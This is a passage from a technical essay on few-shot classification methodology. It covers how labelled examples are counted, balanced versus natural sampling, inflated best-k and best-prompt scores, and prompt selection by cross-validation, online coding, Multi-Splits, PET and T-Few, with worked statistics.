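| Harmful tweets, English training data | 9% | 56 | 178 |
| Harmful tweets, Bulgarian test data | 3% | 167 | 533 |
| A class with a share of 1% | 1% | 500 | 1,600 |

The rarest class largely determines how many examples must be labelled, because the more common classes reach k examples first. But with many classes, some will lag behind by chance even if all are equally common. If the 77 classes in Banking77 were equally common, finding five questions of one particular class would take 385 labels on average, and finding at least five of every class would take around 900. A five-shot training set also contains 385 questions, but labelling only that many would require somebody to have already sorted the questions by class.

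The label budget should include labels that are discarded to keep at most k per class. Suppose the company labels 100 random messages and finds 60 about billing, 35 about faults and 5 about cancellations. If it keeps at most 16 of each, it has 37 examples to learn from. But it paid for 100 labels, and it needed the other 63 to know which messages to leave out. It would probably do better to use all 100.

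Searching for likely examples can reduce the annotation work. To get enough names of each of their 66 types, Ding and colleagues compiled a dictionary of known names for each type, built a search engine to find paragraphs containing them, and selected 1,000 paragraphs per type for people to annotate. The company could search its messages for "cancel" in the same way. It would find cancellations quickly but miss customers who write "please close my account", so its examples would make the class look easier to recognise than it is.

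### Balanced and natural samples

A natural sample is a random draw from the available texts, so common classes appear more often than rare ones. Alex and colleagues chose their 50 examples this way because someone with a new task can't easily choose a balanced set. Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification*, did the same with 16 examples in total. They dropped the usual assumption of equal numbers per label to make the test more realistic and more difficult. Their tasks have 2 to 14 classes, and 16 random examples from 14 equally common classes would cover only about 10 of them on average.

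Balanced sampling does have advantages. *Towards the Effect of Examples on In-Context Learning* (2024) analyses a simplified mathematical model of in-context learning with two classes. Performance on a class drops sharply when it has far fewer examples than the other, so the paper recommends balancing the demonstrations for tasks such as fraud detection. The problem was severe in RAFT's screening task, where Schick and Schütze's fine-tuned models gave the same answer for every unlabelled paper. Their final score of 0.493 is exactly the score for always choosing the more common class. That score implies that only about 2.8% of the test papers passed the screening, so roughly one in four random samples of 50 would not contain a single such paper.

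Balance also makes some experiments easier to interpret. If 90% of the demonstrations and 90% of the test items have the answer "yes", a model can gain accuracy just by answering "yes" more often. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* balances its demonstrations where possible to rule out this explanation.

But a balanced sample gives the learner no information about how common each class is, and may mislead it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a class given a message depends on two things:

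P(class | message) ∝ P(message | class) × P(class)

Suppose a certain wording is ten times as likely in a cancellation as in any other message. If the learner assumes that half of all messages are cancellations, it will give a message with that wording a probability of 10/11, or 91%, of being one. If cancellations are actually 1% of messages, the odds are 10 to 99, and the correct probability is about 9%. A language model doesn't necessarily follow Bayes' rule, but one that picks up class frequencies from its demonstrations will make this kind of error.

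A balanced test set hides how many false alarms a classifier would raise when one class is rare. *Universal Algorithm-Implicit Learning* (2026) defines N-shot learning as having N examples of each label to learn from and the same number of test examples for every label. If a classifier catches 90% of cancellations and wrongly flags 5% of other messages, its accuracy on a balanced test set is 92.5%. But the company would care much more about its results on real messages. In a stream of 1,000 messages with 10 cancellations, it would find 9 of them and raise about 50 false alarms.

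A natural sample gives only a rough estimate of class frequencies. If 10% of messages are cancellations, a random sample of 48 will contain about five, give or take two, so the company's estimate would typically be off by about four percentage points. Frequencies can also change, as in Maggini and colleagues' Bulgarian tweets, which were 13% harmful in the training data and 3% harmful in the test data.

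*Language Model Representations for Efficient Few-Shot Tabular Classification* counts k in total and keeps each data set's original class proportions in the sample. This avoids unlucky draws, but a user would need to know the proportions in advance, which usually means labelling many more examples.

Another option is a method that doesn't take class frequencies from its sample. Min and colleagues compared two ways of scoring a label. The usual, direct method uses the probability of the label given the text. The channel method uses the probability of the text given the label, and they combined it with the assumption that all classes are equally common. With 16 random demonstrations in one prompt, the direct method averaged 34.0% on a four-class news task, and its worst run scored 25.0%, the same as guessing. The channel method averaged 68.5%, with a worst run of 60.6%. Min and colleagues attribute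 the advantage to stability in general, so imbalance is probably only part of the reason, and they used GPT-2, which is now a very old model. But they recommend the channel method, with a small trained prompt, when the labels are imbalanced.

A company that wants balanced examples can still estimate how common each class is by recording how many messages its staff read. If they read 500 random messages to find five cancellations, they know that cancellations make up somewhere near 1% of messages and that the "5-shot" sample required 500 labels.

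### The problem with reporting the best k

The number of demonstrations is a setting, like the template or the order of the demonstrations. In Zhou and Li's tests, more demonstrations were not always better. Schick and Schütze compared GPT-3's published scores for 32 demonstrations with its scores for one. On most tasks the additional demonstrations helped only slightly, and on some they lowered the score, especially for the smaller versions of the model.

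Scores can vary widely with the number of shots. Maggini and colleagues tested the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 on telling hyperpartisan news articles (those with an extreme political slant) from others. Its F1 was 0.751 with one shot, 0.623 with four and 0.587 with ten. They counted shots per class for two-class tasks like this one, so ten shots means 20 articles. The articles average about 735 tokens, so the ten-shot prompt held nearly 15,000 tokens of examples before the article to be classified. That may be why the model did worse, though the choice of example articles may also have affected the scores. On a similar task with headlines of about 13 tokens, the same model scored 0.811 with nine shots. The best number of shots varied with the data set as well as the model.

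Suppose someone reports 0.751 as this model's few-shot score. The prompt contains only two labelled articles, but it took the 628-article test set to find that one shot works better than ten. The test set has therefore served as a development set, and the score depends on 630 labels. A user with ten labelled articles per class would not have known that one shot works better, and might well have put all 20 in the prompt, for a score of 0.587. Picking one of the three settings at random would give 0.654 on average. Maggini and colleagues usefully report how the score changes with k, but presenting the highest score as the result that a user with few labels should expect breaks the few-shot rule.

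*The Few-shot Dilemma* (Tang, Tuncel and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on sorting software requirements into functional ones, which describe what a program should do, and non-functional ones, such as security. It tried eight numbers of demonstrations between 0 and 160. On the larger of its two data sets, several models did best with about 5 to 20 demonstrations and then slowly got worse as more were added. The paper used each model's best number in a comparison with earlier methods, where Llama 3.1 beat the best fine-tuned model by one point, 95% against 94%. This comparison replaced the single test split with ten-fold cross-validation, in which every example serves as a test item once, but the test items still included the examples used to pick the number of demonstrations.

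Part of a best-k score is luck, as with the best of twenty prompts. With eight equally good values of k and 300 test messages, luck would add up to about three points on average, enough to produce a one-point lead. Luck alone probably doesn't explain a 16-point difference like the one in Maggini and colleagues' results. There, knowing which k to use adds far more than luck does, and someone without a development set doesn't know which k that is.

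A researcher can legitimately fix k before testing, for example by always using every labelled example that fits. They can also report the scores for all the values they tried, without singling out the best, or choose k using only the labelled examples the method is allowed. Alex and colleagues did the last of these when they chose between 5, 10, 25 and 50 demonstrations for each task, by hiding one of the 50 examples at a time and predicting its label from the others. The label budget is then all 50, even if the final prompt shows only five. But 50 examples, or the company's 48, are very few for choosing k.

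## Choosing a prompt from the k examples alone

Alex and colleagues chose the number of demonstrations by hiding some of the labelled examples and predicting them from the rest. The same procedure can compare prompts, learning rates or whole methods. There are several ways to divide the examples, and they can lead to different choices.

### Testing on hidden examples

Cross-validation divides the labelled examples into K equal groups, or folds. (This K has nothing to do with the k in "k-shot".) The method learns from all the folds but one and predicts the labels in the fold left out, and it repeats this until every fold has had its turn. The score is the average loss:

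CV(A) = (1/K) Σᵢ L( A(every fold except Fᵢ); Fᵢ )

A is again the learning algorithm, including the prompt, and L is the loss. When each fold contains a single example, the procedure is leave-one-out cross-validation.

Perez and colleagues also tested a criterion based on minimum description length, the principle that a good explanation of some data lets you describe the data briefly. Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the messages and the language model, while only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the labels one at a time, with short codes for labels that the model considers likely. After each label, both sides add it to the examples the model learns from. A label with probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a better method needs fewer bits in total. This procedure is online coding, and its score is

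MDL(A) = (1/K) Σᵢ L( A(folds F₁ to Fᵢ₋₁); Fᵢ )

The method differs from cross-validation only in predicting each fold from the earlier folds, so it has no examples for the first one.

Suppose the company has only five labelled messages and two candidate prompts, one short and one detailed. For leave-one-out cross-validation, its staff put messages 2 to 5 in the prompt as demonstrations and record the probability that the model gives to the right label of message 1. Then they hide message 2 and use the other four, and so on, which takes five runs per prompt. For online coding, the model labels message 1 with no demonstrations, message 2 after seeing message 1, and message 5 after seeing the first four. One run is enough, because the model reads from left to right and produces a probability for each label on the way. These made-up numbers are the probabilities of the right label:

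| Message | Short prompt, leave-one-out | Detailed prompt, leave-one-out | Short prompt, online coding | Detailed prompt, online coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, billing | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2, fault | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 3, billing | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 4, cancellation | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 5, fault | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Average loss | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

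Leave-one-out cross-validation favours the short prompt, but online coding favours the detailed one. Online coding needs 6.3 bits to encode the five labels with the short prompt and 5.6 with the detailed one, compared with 7.9 if all three classes are treated as equally likely every time.

A single message can change which prompt is chosen. If the short prompt had given message 4 a probability of 10% instead of 20%, its leave-one-out loss would have risen to 0.78, and the detailed prompt would have had the lower loss. Message 4 is also the only cancellation, so when the staff hide it, the prompt contains no example of its class. The two prompts would tie on accuracy, since both get four of the five messages right. Perez and colleagues used the logarithmic loss partly to avoid such ties.

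### The 2021 experiments

Perez and colleagues tried both criteria on nine language models, from a version of GPT-2 with 82 million weights to GPT-3 with 175 billion. In their main benchmark, LAMA, a model has to complete facts, such as where Dante was born. They used 41 relations, such as "born in", each with up to 16 candidate prompts and 12 on average. Some prompts were written by hand, and others came from automatic paraphrasing or from sentences in Wikipedia. For each relation, they used each criterion to choose a prompt based on only five examples. To keep the order of the examples from affecting the choice, they averaged over all 120 possible orders.

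On average, prompts chosen by cross-validation or online coding did slightly better than the average prompt, closing 20–40% of the gap to the best prompt but remaining 5 to 7 points below it. With the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random pick.

On any one task, the selected prompt was only slightly more likely than not to beat the average prompt. For most model sizes, it did so about 56% of the time with cross-validation and about 55% with online coding. About 27% of the time, selection lowered accuracy by around 13%. The worst failures were with the largest GPT-3, where 5% of the time the chosen prompt was about 40% worse than the average prompt. Perez and colleagues suggest that larger models may need more examples for a reliable choice, but they did not test this.

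They then looked for a remedy:

- **More examples.** They raised the number from 5 to 40 for the models with up to 6.7 billion weights. Selection did not improve consistently.
- **More computation.** Accuracy stopped improving after about one run of the model for online coding, and after one run per example for cross-validation.
- **More caution.** They added a multiple of the standard deviation to each prompt's average loss, which penalises prompts with erratic results. With the largest GPT-3, the cautious choice beat the average prompt 51% of the time, against 50% for ordinary cross-validation.
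- **Other criteria.** They tried a Bayesian form of cross-validation, a blend of cross-validation and online coding, and a loss that includes the probability of the text as well as the label. All of these chose prompts about as good as random ones.

The reported gap to the best prompt is probably too large. Perez and colleagues measured each prompt on 120 test facts per relation, and they call the best prompts "test-chosen". They describe no separate set of facts for choosing them, so the best prompt seems to have been chosen and scored on the same facts. Some of its lead would then be luck. If 12 prompts all had a true accuracy of 30% and made independent errors, the best would score about 7 points too high on 120 facts, which is as large as the whole reported gap. Real prompts share many errors and do differ in quality, so luck probably explains only part of the gap. But 5 to 7 points is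 an upper bound on what a large development set would have added, and selection may have closed more than 20–40% of the true gap. The comparison with the average prompt does not have this problem, because neither selection criterion used the test facts.

Recalling facts is an unusual task because the model has to pick the answer from about 20,000 possible tokens, so Perez and colleagues repeated the test on RTE and two other SuperGLUE tasks. CB asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and WiC is the word-meaning task. They used three or four handwritten prompts per task and five examples. Cross-validation and online coding almost always did worse than choosing by test accuracy, even with so few prompts to choose from. On CB, the chance that cross-validation beat the average prompt ranged from 1% to 83% depending on model size. With the largest GPT-3,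 there was a 20% chance of losing 15% in accuracy.

For fine-tuning, they chose two settings of ADAPET, the fraction of words to mask and the point at which to stop training. With four values of each, there were 16 combinations. They used 32 labelled examples for each of the eight SuperGLUE tasks, and repeated the experiment with four different sets of 32:

| How they chose the settings | Average score on SuperGLUE |
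|---|---|
| Best of 16 | 77.2 |
| Average of 16 | 73.9 |
| Online coding | 73.4 |
| Cross-validation | 73.0 |
| Worst of 16 | 69.4 |

Cross-validation scored 0.9 points lower than a random choice, but its score had a standard deviation of 2.1 across the four sets, so the difference is not reliable. The 77.2 for the best settings is again optimistic, because those settings were chosen on the same validation examples used to score them.

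In a smaller analysis of ADAPET, cross-validation needed more than 2,000 to 3,000 examples to choose better-than-average settings for WiC and for MultiRC, the reading task. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, 9,000 examples were not enough. Perez and colleagues point out that fine-tuning the same model twice can give quite different results. They retrained the model after choosing its settings, so the second run may have lost some of the advantage of a good choice.

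### Why small samples pick the wrong prompt

A simple calculation shows how hard the choice is. Suppose two prompts have true accuracies p₁ and p₂, and each is tested on n independent examples. The difference between their measured accuracies then has a standard error of

SE = √( (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n )

and, if the errors are roughly normal, the better prompt wins with probability Φ((p₁ − p₂) / SE). Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the given number of standard deviations. For accuracies of 80% and 75% and n = 32, the standard error is 10.4 points, about twice the difference. The better prompt wins 68% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. Picking it 95% of the time takes 1.645² × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.05², or about 376 examples per prompt.

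| True accuracies | Better prompt wins with 32 examples | Examples needed to win 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | 96% | 27 |
| 80% and 70% | 82% | 100 |
| 80% and 75% | 68% | 376 |
| 80% and 79% | 54% | about 8,800 |

The number of examples needed to identify the better of two prompts grows with the inverse square of the difference in their accuracy. Labelled examples are therefore more useful for ruling out bad prompts than for ranking similar ones. Testing both prompts on the same examples reduces the number needed, because an unusually easy or hard sample tends to affect both. If the two prompts' results have a correlation of 0.5, picking a prompt with 80% accuracy over one with 75% accuracy 95% of the time takes about 189 examples instead of 376.

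The more candidate prompts are compared, the more the best score tends to overstate that prompt's true accuracy, as in the earlier example of twenty equally good prompts. With 16 candidates, the best score is on average about 1.77 standard errors too high, or about 12 points if the true accuracy is 80% and there are 32 examples.

The candidates normally do differ, and then selection gains something. Let s be the standard deviation of the prompts' true accuracies and e the standard error with which the examples measure each one. If both are roughly normal and the errors are independent, the share of the gap between the average and the best prompt that selection closes is, on average,

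ρ = s / √(s² + e²)

which is also the correlation between measured and true accuracy. Take prompts whose true accuracies average 80% and vary by 5 points:

| Labelled examples | Standard error of each measurement | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.9 points | 27% |
| 32 | 7.1 points | 58% |
| 48 | 5.8 points | 65% |
| 376 | 2.1 points | 92% |

The figure for five examples is within the 20–40% that Perez and colleagues measured, but the match is rough because they used a different loss and their best prompt appears better than it is. The formula also predicts a clear improvement by 40 examples, which they did not find. One possible reason is that the extra examples also served as demonstrations. A model with 40 demonstrations may depend less on the wording of the prompt, so the differences between prompts would shrink along with the measurement error.

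For the company, the answer depends mostly on how much its candidate prompts differ. With 48 examples and a spread of 5 points, leave-one-out cross-validation could close about two-thirds of the gap. With a spread of 2 points, it would close only a third of a gap that would be small anyway. These estimates are optimistic because they treat the 48 tests on hidden examples as independent, even though the same messages keep reappearing as demonstrations.

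### Splitting the labels several ways

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *FewNLU*, argued that the way developers split their labels matters, and proposed a method called Multi-Splits. It works as follows:

1. Split the labelled examples at random into a training half and a development half. Do this K times, so that there are K different splits.
2. For each candidate setting, train a model on each training half and score it on the matching development half.
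3. Average the K development scores, and choose the setting with the best average.
4. To evaluate the method, report the average test score of the K models that used the chosen setting. To build the best classifier for actual use, train again on all the labelled examples with that setting.

In cross-validation, using more folds leaves fewer examples for development each time. With 64 examples, four folds leave 16. Multi-Splits keeps half the examples for development regardless of the number of splits, so a developer with more computing time can add splits to make the average steadier.

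Zheng and colleagues compared Multi-Splits with five other strategies, using PET to fine-tune DeBERTa, a Microsoft language model, on seven SuperGLUE tasks. They used 64 labelled examples per task and four splits. For each strategy, they measured the test score of the chosen setting and the rank correlation between development and test scores over all the settings. A rank correlation of 1 means that the development scores rank the settings in the same order as the test scores.

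| Strategy | Average test score | Rank correlation with test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Splits | 79.00 | 0.72 |
| Cross-validation, four folds | 78.72 | 0.44 |
| Bagging (training examples drawn with replacement) | 77.62 | 0.67 |
| Minimum description length | 77.00 | 0.37 |
| Training and development sets drawn separately, so they may overlap | 76.89 | 0.61 |
| Split by similarity of the texts | 75.44 | 0.57 |

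Multi-Splits ranked the settings much better than cross-validation did, but its test score was only 0.28 points higher. On single tasks, the four models' test scores often had standard deviations of 1 to 5 points, so the two strategies effectively tied. Zheng and colleagues point out that Multi-Splits did as well with 32 training examples per model as cross-validation did with 48, and conclude that the difficulty of choosing settings limits few-shot performance more than a lack of training data does. The result could equally mean that the gain from better choices offset the loss from fewer training examples.

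Their results with 32 labelled examples in total support the second reading. Multi-Splits still ranked the settings better than cross-validation, with a correlation of 0.57 against 0.31. But it left only 16 examples for training, and cross-validation had the higher test score, 74.61 against 73.62. Zheng and colleagues write that the number of labels does not change their conclusion, but this is true only for the correlation, not for the test score.

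Leave-one-out cross-validation did badly in these experiments. On three tasks with 64 examples, its rank correlations were −0.80, −0.51 and 0.20, so on two of them it tended to prefer the worse settings. On RTE, the setting it chose scored 63.9, against 79.4 for Multi-Splits. Zheng and colleagues attribute the poor results to having only one development example in each split. Fine-tuning also uses the development examples to decide which saved version of the model to keep, and one example provides very little information for that decision. In-context learning doesn't involve this decision, so the results are weaker evidence against using leave-one-out cross-validation to choose prompts.

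The experiments also indicate which settings are worth tuning. On RTE, test scores had a standard deviation of 10 points across prompt wordings and 0.65 points across learning rates. With other settings fixed, five wordings scored between 61% and 80%. By the calculation above, about 27 examples are enough to tell a 60% prompt from an 80% one. On three of the four tasks, changing how often the model was checked on the development examples changed the development score by 2 to 3 points but the test score by about a point or less, so tuning that setting mostly fits chance variation in the development score.

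### What "32-shot" means in FewNLU

Zheng and colleagues then re-scored the main few-shot methods with Multi-Splits, and describe these runs as using 32 labelled examples for training. Their results for PET with DeBERTa match those of the 64-label experiment on every task, including the standard deviations, so the count of 32 leaves out another 32 labelled examples used to choose the settings. PET scored 79.00 in these runs but 73.62 with only 32 labels in total, so treating the higher score as a 32-label result would overestimate the method by more than five points.

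Differences in setup also affect how the re-scored results compare with the older ones. The older results come from the original papers, which used about 32 training examples and various ways of choosing settings, while the new ones use 64 labels and one rule for all the methods. All of these results are for ALBERT, an older language model. P-tuning is a variant of PET that learns numerical vectors and uses them as part of the prompt.

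| Method | RTE, earlier → new | WiC, earlier → new | COPA, earlier → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| PET | 69.8 → 72.8 | 52.4 → 53.9 | 95.0 → 81.8 |
| ADAPET | 76.5 → 74.3 | 54.4 → 58.1 | 89.0 → 81.8 |
| P-tuning | 76.5 → 63.3 | 56.3 → 55.5 | 87.0 → 85.3 |

Scores fell most on COPA, a task about causes and effects, even though the new runs had more labels. In the original papers, ADAPET beat P-tuning on COPA and lost to it on WiC, but the new scores reverse both results.

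The re-scoring also qualifies Perez and colleagues' finding about ADAPET. They chose its settings without a development set and got 73.0, which they compared with PET's published 74.1. Zheng and colleagues used the same rule to choose settings for both methods, and ADAPET scored higher than PET with ALBERT, 74.4 to 70.7. With the larger DeBERTa, both scored 79.0. Taking away a development set lowers ADAPET's score, but whether it then falls below PET's depends on how PET's settings were chosen.

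### Prompt optimisers and small development sets

Today's prompt optimisers search a far larger space than the 16 prompts of 2021, usually with hundreds of labels. *PIAST* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2025) describes one that uses fewer. A language model writes a set of demonstrations for the task. The program then repeatedly estimates which demonstration contributes least and replaces, drops or keeps it, depending on accuracy on labelled training examples. The finished prompt contains no real labelled examples.

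They tested several versions on seven classification tasks with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In the table, "subjectivity" is the task of telling opinions from factual statements.

| Version | Labels used in the search | Average accuracy | Film-review sentiment | Subjectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten instruction only | none | 75.6 | 92.7 | 58.0 |
| With the model's own demonstrations | none | 78.0 | 95.0 | 59.5 |
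| After a search | part of the training set | 81.5 | 95.4 | 75.9 |
| After a longer search | the full training set | 82.8 | 95.9 | 81.0 |

The labels and the extra computing time together added 4.8 points to the average. Almost two-thirds of that gain came from the subjectivity task, where the model's own first demonstrations were poor. On film reviews, scoring thousands of answers added less than a point. This fits the calculation above, since a search can gain most where candidates differ greatly. Batorski and Swoboda do not report a search on a few dozen labels.

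A prompt that does better than another on a small development set can do worse on new examples. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, used an optimiser to improve the instructions of a fact-checking system, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, that decides whether evidence supports a claim. On a development set of 24 examples, two of the rewritten versions each got 16 right, one more than the original instructions. On 120 new examples, one rewrite scored 59.2% and the other 50.8%, compared with 53.3% for the original.

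Even the successful rewrite's gain is uncertain. The gain of 5.8 points had a p-value of 0.016, but Ji had tested seven alternatives, and correcting for that raised the p-value to about 0.11. Rerunning the original instructions could also shift their score by about 3.3 points. A second sample of 120 examples showed a gain of 5 points, so the improvement may well be real. Getting even this much evidence took 240 labelled examples beyond the development set, five times as many as the company has.

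*LAMP* classifies images by mixing predictions from several layers of a model that links images and text. It uses labelled validation images to choose the mixture from 337 candidates. The satellite photos have ten classes, so with one validation image per class, only 11 different accuracies are possible and most candidates must tie. This is presumably why the search nearly always fell back on the baseline. With four images per class, the search achieved 62% and 72% of the gain from the full validation set on the two models tested.

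The developer could instead have used those four images per class for learning. Averaged over eleven data sets, going from 4 to 8 shots raised the plain baseline's accuracy by 3.1 points with one model and 3.3 with the other. At 4 shots, LAMP beat the baseline by 1.4 and 1.6 points, using the full validation sets to choose its mixture. The baseline's settings also came from the full validation sets, so neither figure is a true few-shot result. But if the same holds without them, learning from four extra images per class improves accuracy about twice as much as using a large validation set to choose the mixture.

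On ImageNet, a collection of everyday photos in 1,000 classes, LAMP follows the published code of earlier methods and uses the same 50,000 images to choose its settings and to compute its score. Luck hardly inflates the result, because with so many images the standard error is only about 0.2 points. The larger problem is that these images add 50 labels per class, so a score reported as "16-shot" depends on 66 labelled examples per class.

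### Labelling the examples that separate the candidates

A developer who can label a few more examples can choose which ones to label. When two prompts are tested on the same messages, only the messages that exactly one of them gets right affect the comparison. If the prompts have accuracies of 80% and 75% and their results correlate at 0.5, these make up about 18% of messages, or about 33 of the 189 needed to pick the better prompt 95% of the time. In a task with two classes, these are exactly the messages on which the prompts give different answers, so the company could find them by running both prompts on unlabelled messages. Its staff would then label about 33 messages instead of 189. With three classes they would need to label somewhat more, because the prompts can also give different answers when both are wrong.

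Select-LLM extends this idea to any number of candidates. Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, designed it to find the best language model for a task, starting from a pool of unlabelled queries and every candidate's answers to them. It begins by giving all the candidates the same probability of being the best. At each step, it asks a person to label the query q with the smallest value of

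Σⱼ Σₖ P(fⱼ) P(fₖ) s(fⱼ(q), fₖ(q))

where P(fⱼ) is the current probability that model fⱼ is the best, and s measures how similar two answers are, from 0 to 1. The sum is small when the models most likely to be best disagree. With three equally likely models and s equal to 1 for identical labels and 0 otherwise, a message on which all three agree scores 1, a two-to-one split scores 0.56, and three different answers score 0.33. Select-LLM would send the last message to the company's staff first.

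After a person supplies the right answer r, Select-LLM multiplies each model's probability by exp(s(r, fⱼ(q)) / τ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. This shifts probability toward models whose answers resemble r. The number τ controls how strongly each label counts. Select-LLM sets τ without any labels, using the models' average agreement with one another as a stand-in for correctness.

Durmazkeser and colleagues tested Select-LLM on 23 data sets with 156 models. To find the best model with certainty, it needed between 14.9% and 81.8% fewer labels than the strongest alternative on each data set. These relative savings do not mean that a handful of labels is enough. Stopping early can also be risky. On a set of school maths problems, at the point where Select-LLM found the best model 70% of the time, its choice fell at least 14.4% short of the best model in the worst 5% of trials, compared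 with 2.4% for randomly chosen examples. Select-LLM had the smaller shortfall on most data sets, but it is least dependable early on, when a developer with very few labels would have to stop.

The same rule should work for prompts, since each combination of model and prompt can be treated as a candidate, but Durmazkeser and colleagues tested it only on whole models. The rule would suit a company that has thousands of unlabelled messages and can run every candidate on them. The messages labelled for this selection still count towards the label budget. They are also a poor sample for measuring accuracy, because Select-LLM picks messages on which the candidates disagree, and those tend to be harder than the messages the company will receive in future.

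## Doing without a choice: fixed settings, ensembles and unlabelled signals

A developer who can't reliably pick the best prompt from a few dozen labelled examples can instead use several prompts at once, keep the same settings for every task, or judge prompts by how the model behaves on unlabelled texts. Each approach replaces the missing development set with an assumption, and several also rely on labelled data from other tasks.

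### Training with every prompt

PET (pattern-exploiting training), the method that Schick and Schütze tested without a development set, uses several prompts at once. Its templates, called patterns, have a gap for the label word, such as the customer's message followed by "Question: What is this message about? Answer:" and the gap. The method has three steps:

1. The developer writes several patterns, and PET fine-tunes a separate copy of the language model with each one, using the same labelled examples.
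2. All the copies label a set of unlabelled texts, and PET takes a weighted average of their probabilities for each text.
3. An ordinary classifier trains on those texts, with the averaged probabilities as its targets. Researchers call this distillation.

The developer never chooses a pattern, and a mistake that only one pattern causes has little effect on the average.

Schick and Schütze tested PET on classifying news articles by topic, Yelp reviews by star rating, and Yahoo questions by topic. They wrote 23 patterns per task and used 1,000 unlabelled texts, with either 10 or 100 labelled examples in total. They repeated the experiments with five training sets of each size. PET consistently scored higher than the best single pattern. The comparison is demanding because a developer would need test labels to know which pattern was best.

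Part of PET's advantage comes from the unlabelled texts, which the single-pattern models never saw. Even with one pattern, PET did much better than the average single-pattern model. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the gain comes from combining patterns.

The remaining decisions mattered little. PET with four patterns did almost as well as with all 23. Schick and Schütze also added patterns made of random words to three good ones, and accuracy hardly changed even when the random patterns made up more than half of the set. Question-and-answer patterns did best on average for every task and both training sizes, and nearly always for other language models too. The learning rate was the most important setting, and the same two values did best on all three tasks.

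The company has plenty of unlabelled messages, but not every developer does. Schick and Schütze therefore had GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, write texts in the style of one or two training examples. In all but one case, a final classifier trained on these generated texts had accuracy within one percentage point of one trained on real texts.

### PET's score on RAFT

Schick and Schütze then applied what they had learned to RAFT's eleven practical tasks, which have hidden test labels. They wrote four question-and-answer patterns per task, trained three models with each, and mostly kept their default settings. These are some of the F1 scores, on a scale to 100:

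| Task | PET | GPT-3 | Non-expert humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of side effects of drugs | 82.2 | 68.6 | 83.0 |
| Bank customers' questions, 77 classes | 59.3 | 29.9 | 60.7 |
| Terms of service | 57.6 | 57.4 | 62.7 |
| Hateful tweets | 48.3 | 52.6 | 72.2 |
| Average of all eleven | 69.6 | 62.7 | 73.5 |

PET came close to the human score on seven tasks and did comparatively badly on legal texts and social media.

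The bank task needed the most improvisation, because its 50 labelled examples include none from many of the classes. Schick and Schütze turned it into yes-or-no questions about whether a topic fits a customer's question. Each labelled example supplied one correct pair and four wrong ones. After a first round of training, they used the two unlabelled questions that seemed most likely to belong to each class to train a second round of models. The test labels are hidden, so nobody can tell which of these steps helped.

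For PET's run on RAFT, Schick and Schütze chose the form and number of the patterns, and the settings, on three other tasks where they had thousands of test labels. They did not use RAFT scores or the 50 RAFT examples to make these choices. They also picked a larger language model, ALBERT, because it had done well in earlier few-shot work. In Perez and colleagues' terms this is multi-distribution few-shot learning, although Schick and Schütze call it true few-shot learning in their title. The result shows that a recipe developed on news, reviews and questions transfers to many other tasks, but not that 50 labels are enough to develop one.

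PET also had more texts to learn from than GPT-3 did. On RAFT the unlabelled texts are the test inputs themselves, between 150 and 5,000 per task, as the benchmark's rules allow. The final classifier trained on the same texts on which RAFT scored it, though without their true labels. The company can do the same with a fixed backlog of messages and expect a similar benefit. But the score may be too optimistic for next month's messages, which may mention new products or problems that the unlabelled texts did not cover.

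### One recipe for every task

A later method, T-Few, scored 75.8 on RAFT, above both PET and the human baseline, without using unlabelled texts. Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022, *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*) designed it as a single recipe that developers apply to every new task without adjustment.

T-Few starts from T0, a model with 11 billion weights already trained on labelled data from many tasks. Fine-tuning leaves these weights unchanged and learns only a few lists of numbers, which scale the signals passing through the model up or down. The numbers all start at 1, so at first the model behaves as before. Storing them takes 4.2 megabytes, compared with 41.5 gigabytes for T0.

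The training loss is a plain sum of three terms:

L = L_LM + L_UL + L_LN

L_LM is the usual loss, which is low when the model gives the right answer a high probability. L_UL rises when the model gives wrong answers a high probability. L_LN compares the answers by their likelihood per token, so that long labels are not at a disadvantage. Liu and colleagues gave the three terms equal weight partly to avoid adding settings to tune. Training always takes 1,000 steps of eight examples, and at each step every example gets a random template instead of the best one.

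Liu and colleagues chose this recipe by testing its ingredients on a version of T0 with 3 billion weights, using nine data sets that T0's makers had kept out of its training. The two extra loss terms raised accuracy from 60.7% to 63.3%. The scaling method did better than nine published alternatives and was the only one to beat fine-tuning all the weights. Training the scaling numbers beforehand on T0's own training tasks added another 1.2 points. All these figures come from the test examples of the nine data sets, or from validation examples where test labels were not public.

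T-Few's scores therefore belong to two settings. Its 72.4% on the nine development data sets, against 66.6% for GPT-3, is a tuned score because the recipe was tuned on those tasks. On RAFT, Liu and colleagues used the recipe unchanged with the standard prompts, and they could not tune it there because the test labels were hidden. The resulting score of 75.8 is multi-distribution, since each RAFT task used only its own 50 labels but the recipe also depended on thousands of labels from other tasks.

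Using a fixed recipe assumes that what worked on the development tasks will work on the new one. Even within T-Few, the components interact. On the full-sized T0, accuracy fell by 1.6% without the preparatory training, by 4.1% without the extra loss terms, and by only 2.5% without both. The preparatory training seems to help when the extra loss terms are used and to hurt otherwise.

### Averaging over settings

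Where the best settings vary a lot between tasks, a developer can use a range of settings instead of one. Luo and colleagues propose this in FewTrans, their benchmark for few-shot image classification. For each new task they fine-tune the model once with every setting in a grid, and average the scores that the resulting classifiers give to each class:

S(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ gᵢ(x)

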